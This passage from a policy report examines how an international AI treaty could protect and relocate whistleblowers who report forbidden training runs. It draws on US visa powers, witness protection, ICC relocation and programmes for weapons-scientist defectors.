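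The treaty body could also notify Interpol automatically. People can already warn the commission before any notice exists, and since November 2025 it has had to pass their information to Interpol's headquarters. But the commission says it will do nothing more unless the person applies again later. The ECBA believes that Interpol previously often blocked incoming data until the commission had decided. Interpol's members could pass a resolution restoring that practice for anyone the treaty body named. They have already used resolutions to clarify how Interpol's constitution applies to refugees.

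A warning to Interpol could itself reveal the whistleblower's identity to her government, because police officers on loan from member countries work at Interpol's headquarters. The treaty body should therefore send one only with her consent, and normally only after her government has identified her, for example by charging her or cancelling her passport.

Interpol cannot recall a diffusion that police have already received by e-mail, so treaty members also need a rule for their own officers. If someone they stop says she has made a protected report, officers should contact the treaty body, which would confirm the report within hours. They should then release her unless there is independent evidence of another crime. Countries outside the treaty would have no such duty, so the treaty body should give whistleblowers a list of those countries before they book a flight.

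## Relocation programmes for defectors and witnesses

Asylum would let the engineer stay in Canada, but it would not give her a job, a home or protection from people sent to find her. Governments and courts have given some of this help to spies, criminal informants, trial witnesses and weapons scientists. Nobody designed the programmes below for whistleblowers, but an AI treaty could borrow parts of several.

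| Programme | Who decides | Scale | What the person gets | What she gives in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence admissions | CIA, Justice Department and immigration authorities | Up to 100 people a year, relatives included | Permanent residence at once | Help with national security or intelligence |
| US S visa | Justice Department and immigration service, at a law enforcement agency's request | Up to 250 informants a year, plus relatives | Up to three years, then possibly permanent residence | Information on a criminal or terrorist organization |
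| US witness protection | Justice Department | About 19,000 people since 1971 | New identity, housing, and an allowance until she can support herself | Testimony and secrecy |
| International Criminal Court relocation | The court and the host state | 24 agreements with states | A move abroad with close relatives | Usually testimony |
| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act | US immigration service | 750 scientists, later 950, plus families | Permanent residence without a job offer | Nothing beyond having the expertise |
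| International Science and Technology Center | The governments that fund it | Tens of thousands of scientists | Pay for research in her own country | Civilian work |
| Resolution 1441 | UN inspectors, with the person's consent | No limit | Travel out of Iraq with her family | An interview |

### American admission powers

The quickest of these routes is a power that Congress gave the CIA in 1949. It applies to foreigners whose admission serves national security or is essential to the intelligence mission. They and their immediate families become permanent residents even if immigration law would otherwise exclude them, according to FindLaw's *Admission of essential aliens; limitation on number*. The limit of 100 people includes relatives, so 25 families of four would reach it.

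The CIA (1949) told a congressional committee that the power served the national intelligence mission and had nothing to do with humanitarian immigration proposals. The engineer would therefore qualify only if American intelligence wanted what she knew, and it might be more interested in Chinese training methods than in the treaty violation. Accepting the offer would also support China's claim that she was a spy.

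Beri and Baker recommend S visas for foreign AI whistleblowers, but few of them would currently qualify. An informant must know about a criminal or terrorist organization, and in criminal cases her presence must be essential to an American investigation or prosecution. Someone who exposed a chip-smuggling ring might qualify. An engineer who reported a training run that Beijing ordered in Hangzhou probably would not, because the run is unlikely to be a crime under American law.

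The United States has never come close to using all its S visas. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), it admitted 511 informants between fiscal year 1995 and May 2004, or just over 50 a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonimmigrant and Immigrant Visa Categories* (2024) shows that the State Department issued none in fiscal 2023 or 2024, although that count omits people who switched to S status inside the country.

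Approval delays are a serious problem for anyone in danger. The *Audit of the Department of Justice's Use of Immigration Sponsorship Programs* (2019), by the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, quotes one agent who had waited eight years for an approval and another whose fastest case took five years. Informants must also waive most of their rights to contest deportation until they become permanent residents, according to a document published by NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers.

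Law enforcement agencies mostly use temporary measures instead. Of 5,496 sponsorships active between fiscal 2015 and 2017, only 104 were S visas and two used the CIA power. The rest were parole, which lets someone enter temporarily, or deferred action, which postpones deportation. The inspector general found 18 cases in which agencies failed to renew or end a sponsorship on time and left the person in the country illegally. A similar oversight could lead to the engineer's deportation to China.

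A US law on nuclear materials is a better model for AI. *50 USC 47c* (OpenJurist) allows three senior officials to jointly grant permanent residence to a foreigner and her immediate family if her information about illegal nuclear material or weapons earns an official reward. Congress could extend the law to cover information about forbidden AI training runs. A whistleblower would not have to testify at a trial or be useful to the CIA to qualify. But she would have to receive the reward before she could get residence, so she would still need somewhere safe to wait while officials checked her report.

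### Witness protection and the International Criminal Court

The US Marshals Service runs the American witness protection programme. It gives witnesses and their families new names and documents, moves them to another part of the country, and helps them find work. They must testify, obey the law and avoid revealing who they are. The Marshals say that nobody who followed the rules has been killed while under active protection. But participants give up their old careers and most contact with the people they knew.

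The International Criminal Court in The Hague has no territory or police force of its own, and an AI treaty body would have the same problem. The court's staff assess the danger to a witness, but a state must agree to take her. Coalition for the ICC's *Is enough being done to protect ICC witnesses?* calls relocation a last resort. An expert interviewed in International Justice Monitor's *Relocation of a witness does not entail life protection by the ICC* says that relocation does not mean protection for life.

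In 2024, the International Criminal Court had 124 member states and 24 relocation agreements. Several of the states that had signed agreements had never taken anyone. In its *Report of the Court on Cooperation* (2024), the court urged them to accept "even only one family per year". It signed no new agreements in the following twelve months.

By September 2025 the court was protecting or had relocated 137 witnesses and victims, along with about 616 dependants (International Criminal Court (2025)). The number of dependants is an estimate that assumes 4.5 for each person at risk. If a similar ratio held for AI whistleblowers, relocating 20 of them a year would mean finding places for 110 people, more than the CIA's annual limit. Engineers may have smaller households, but their parents and siblings could also be in danger.

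### Paying weapons scientists to move or to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would go to work for countries such as Iran. They responded with two opposite policies.

The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 made it easier for up to 750 scientists to move to the United States, not counting spouses and children. Applicants needed expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced defence-related fields, but they did not need a job offer. The scheme lapsed after four years, and Congress revived it in 2002 and raised the total to 950. The law had a security purpose, but it admitted scientists for their expertise and did not require them to reveal any secrets.

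The International Science and Technology Center paid former weapons scientists to stay where they were. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in 1992, and it began work in Moscow in 1994. The scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the centre paid them directly for their time. Russia withdrew in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

Research suggests this kind of support helped. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about 20% would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were less willing to go. The grants may not have caused all the difference, since scientists who seek Western money may already prefer to work with the West.

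An AI treaty could similarly pay for permitted research at laboratories that had to stop large training runs. Their staff would then have less reason to join a secret project and less to lose by reporting one.

### The offer to Iraqi scientists

Resolution 1441 allowed UN inspectors to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad, but they never did. The first people they approached inside Iraq refused to speak alone, and the inspectors held only 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested there between January and March 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

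Most of the scientists apparently never received an offer to leave, so it is misleading to say that they turned one down. On 7 March the chief inspector, Hans Blix, said he intended to request interviews abroad "shortly", according to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry. Inspections ended ten days later, and the war began that week.

The trips faced several obstacles. Iraq had effectively ruled them out by January, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003). Scientists who left and talked could expect the regime to treat them as traitors. The resolution did not define "family members", so scientists could not know which relatives might come, and it did not oblige any country to let them settle. The US Senate passed a bill to admit Iraqi scientists, but it never became law. Many scientists may also have had nothing to reveal, since Iraq turned out to have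 no active weapons programmes.

The inspectors and the American government also disagreed about the purpose of the offer. Nadis reports in *Spiriting away scientists* that the Bush administration pressed the inspectors to encourage defections, and that some American officials favoured removing experts by force. Blix insisted on consent and said his team was not "a defection agency", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He was right to resist, because even fewer scientists would have agreed to an interview if they had thought it might end with their removal from the country.

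An engineer who reports a violation would need to know which country would take her, which relatives could come and how long they could stay. An AI treaty should settle these questions in advance.

### Two defectors who went back

Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan in August 1995 with his brother and their wives, both daughters of Saddam Hussein. Iraq's government feared what he would reveal, so it handed inspectors a huge collection of documents, which it claimed he had hidden on a farm. It also admitted putting biological agents into weapons. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had since destroyed its banned weapons.

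Kamel was safe in Jordan but had no future there. He hoped to lead the opposition to Saddam, but other exiles wanted nothing to do with a man who had served the regime for so long, and his hosts lost interest in him. In February 1996 he accepted a promise of pardon and went home. Members of his clan killed him and his brother three days later.

Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior officer in the KGB, the Soviet security service, defected through the American embassy in Rome in August 1985. His information helped identify two former American intelligence employees who had sold secrets to Moscow. CIA officers questioned him for weeks and kept him under guard. He had asked for secrecy, but news of his defection reached the press. A woman he loved, the wife of a Soviet diplomat in Canada, refused to join him.

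On 2 November, Yurchenko left his CIA escort at the table in a Washington restaurant and went to the Soviet compound. Two days later he told reporters that the CIA had kidnapped and drugged him. He then flew to Moscow. His defection was probably genuine, given the quality of his information, though some people think he was a Soviet plant all along.

Neither man was a typical whistleblower, and two famous cases cannot show how often resettlement fails. But both went back at least partly because of isolation and disappointment, problems that guards cannot solve. The engineer would need a friend or counsellor who had no interest in getting more information from her, and a warning that a promise of pardon might be a trap.

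### How resettled people fare

The roughly 34,000 North Koreans who have arrived in South Korea are the best-studied group of defectors. South Korea's intelligence service questions them first. They then take a three-month course on life in the South and receive cash and help with housing. The state pays extra for valuable secrets, and in 2017 it raised the maximum payment to 1 billion won, then worth nearly $900,000.

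North Korean defectors in South Korea earn less than other South Koreans. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Hana Foundation, a public body that supports them, defectors with jobs made about 2.46 million won a month, 18% less than the general population's 3.01 million. Yet nearly 80% said they were satisfied with life in the South. The government knows of only about 30 who returned to the North in the decade to 2022, though there may be others.

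The wage gap probably has little bearing on AI engineers, because most of these defectors are women from poor border provinces, and many had to learn new skills. Soviet-bloc officials who defected to the United States may be a closer comparison. Some knew a great deal but struggled to find suitable work after the CIA finished questioning them. The Jamestown Foundation, now a research institute, started in 1984 partly to help such people earn a living by writing and lecturing.

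### What would suit an AI engineer

An AI engineer has skills that employers want almost everywhere, so she could probably support herself within months if she had a work permit and spoke the language. But Beri and Baker point out that AI whistleblowers may give up very lucrative careers, and that the industry is small enough for former colleagues to shun them.

Hiding her would be much harder than hiding a typical criminal witness, because her papers, code and conference photographs are online and people in her field would recognise her work. A new name would hide her best, but she could not then show an employer her degree or publications, so she would lose the career that makes her easy to resettle.

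In most cases it would be better for a whistleblower to keep her name and hide her address. She would need secure devices, a contact in the local police and an employer who did not advertise where she worked. A full change of identity makes sense if she faces a credible threat to her life, and the programme should then pay for retraining.

Her skills also create a conflict of interest for the host country. American or Canadian companies might want to hire her for what she knows about a Chinese competitor's methods, and intelligence officers might make her residence permit depend on sharing that knowledge. Either would turn a report about one violation into a transfer of technology. The treaty should forbid host countries from demanding anything beyond the report.

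A temporary ban on working for a rival developer would reduce the problem, but only if someone paid her in the meantime. The treaty body could employ her itself, for example to develop inspection methods. It should keep her away from inspections in her own country, where her presence would give the government an excuse to reject the findings.

### A national scheme or one run by the treaty body

A national government can issue visas, provide police protection and act within hours, but it will favour people who are useful to it. The United States might welcome a Chinese engineer and ignore a Kenyan data labeller with equally good evidence. An American who reported on her own government could not realistically expect help from the CIA.

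A treaty body could treat all defectors and witnesses alike, and accepting its help would look less like defecting to a rival. But it would have to ask a state to accept each person, and the International Criminal Court's experience shows that states could keep refusing.

The most workable arrangement is probably for each member to promise a fixed number of places a year when it joins, and for the treaty body to choose who gets them. The host could refuse someone only on narrow security grounds, and would then have to offer the place to another person. If 24 states each took one family a year of the size the court assumes, they could accept about 130 people a year in total. The treaty body should keep relocated people's addresses out of the information it shares with member governments, which under the MIRI draft would include the United States and China.

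The existing programmes differ on which relatives they admit. The CIA power covers only "immediate family", whereas the S visa law also admits parents and adult children. The treaty should follow the S visa on this point. It could also admit relatives who escape later, since moving a large family at once might alert the authorities.

The cost would be modest. If housing, protection and living expenses came to $500,000 per household over the first three years, taking in twenty new households a year would cost about $10 million annually. Humanity United's *Witnesses Needed* reports that the International Criminal Court once spent close to that amount each year on its whole victims and witnesses unit. A few families who needed guards for life could raise the bill considerably, but it would still be small compared with the price of a large computing cluster.

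### False claims and brain drain

A generous offer would attract people who had nothing to report. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined an Energy Department programme that, like the centre in Moscow, paid former Soviet weapons scientists. More than half of the scientists in the projects it reviewed did not claim to have worked on weapons of mass destruction. This partly reflects lax screening, since the programme could have asked scientists about their past work.

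The people most tempted to invent a story would probably be those with few other ways to emigrate, and many of them could not answer detailed questions about the cluster they described. Leading AI engineers would probably be less tempted, since they can often get an ordinary work visa. A dishonest insider would be harder to catch, because real knowledge makes an invented story more convincing, as it did with Curveball.

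Splitting the offer into two stages would help. The engineer would get temporary safety as soon as the treaty body confirmed her identity and her access to the facts. Permanent residence would follow if investigators found that she had reported honestly. Residence should not depend on proof of a violation, because that requirement would encourage people to exaggerate and would send an honest engineer back to China if the company had moved the chips before inspectors arrived.

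Brain drain is a weaker objection. Losing twenty engineers a year would make little difference to a country with thousands of AI researchers, although losing three from a small secret project could delay it badly. A government that kept the treaty would lose almost nobody this way, because few insiders would have anything to report.

China could still suspect that other countries were using the programme to recruit its best people. The suspicion would be reasonable if most of them went to work for American AI companies. Publishing the number of families relocated each year, without names or countries of origin, would let China see how small the programme was. Members could also send Chinese and American whistleblowers to countries that have no leading AI developer but can protect them.
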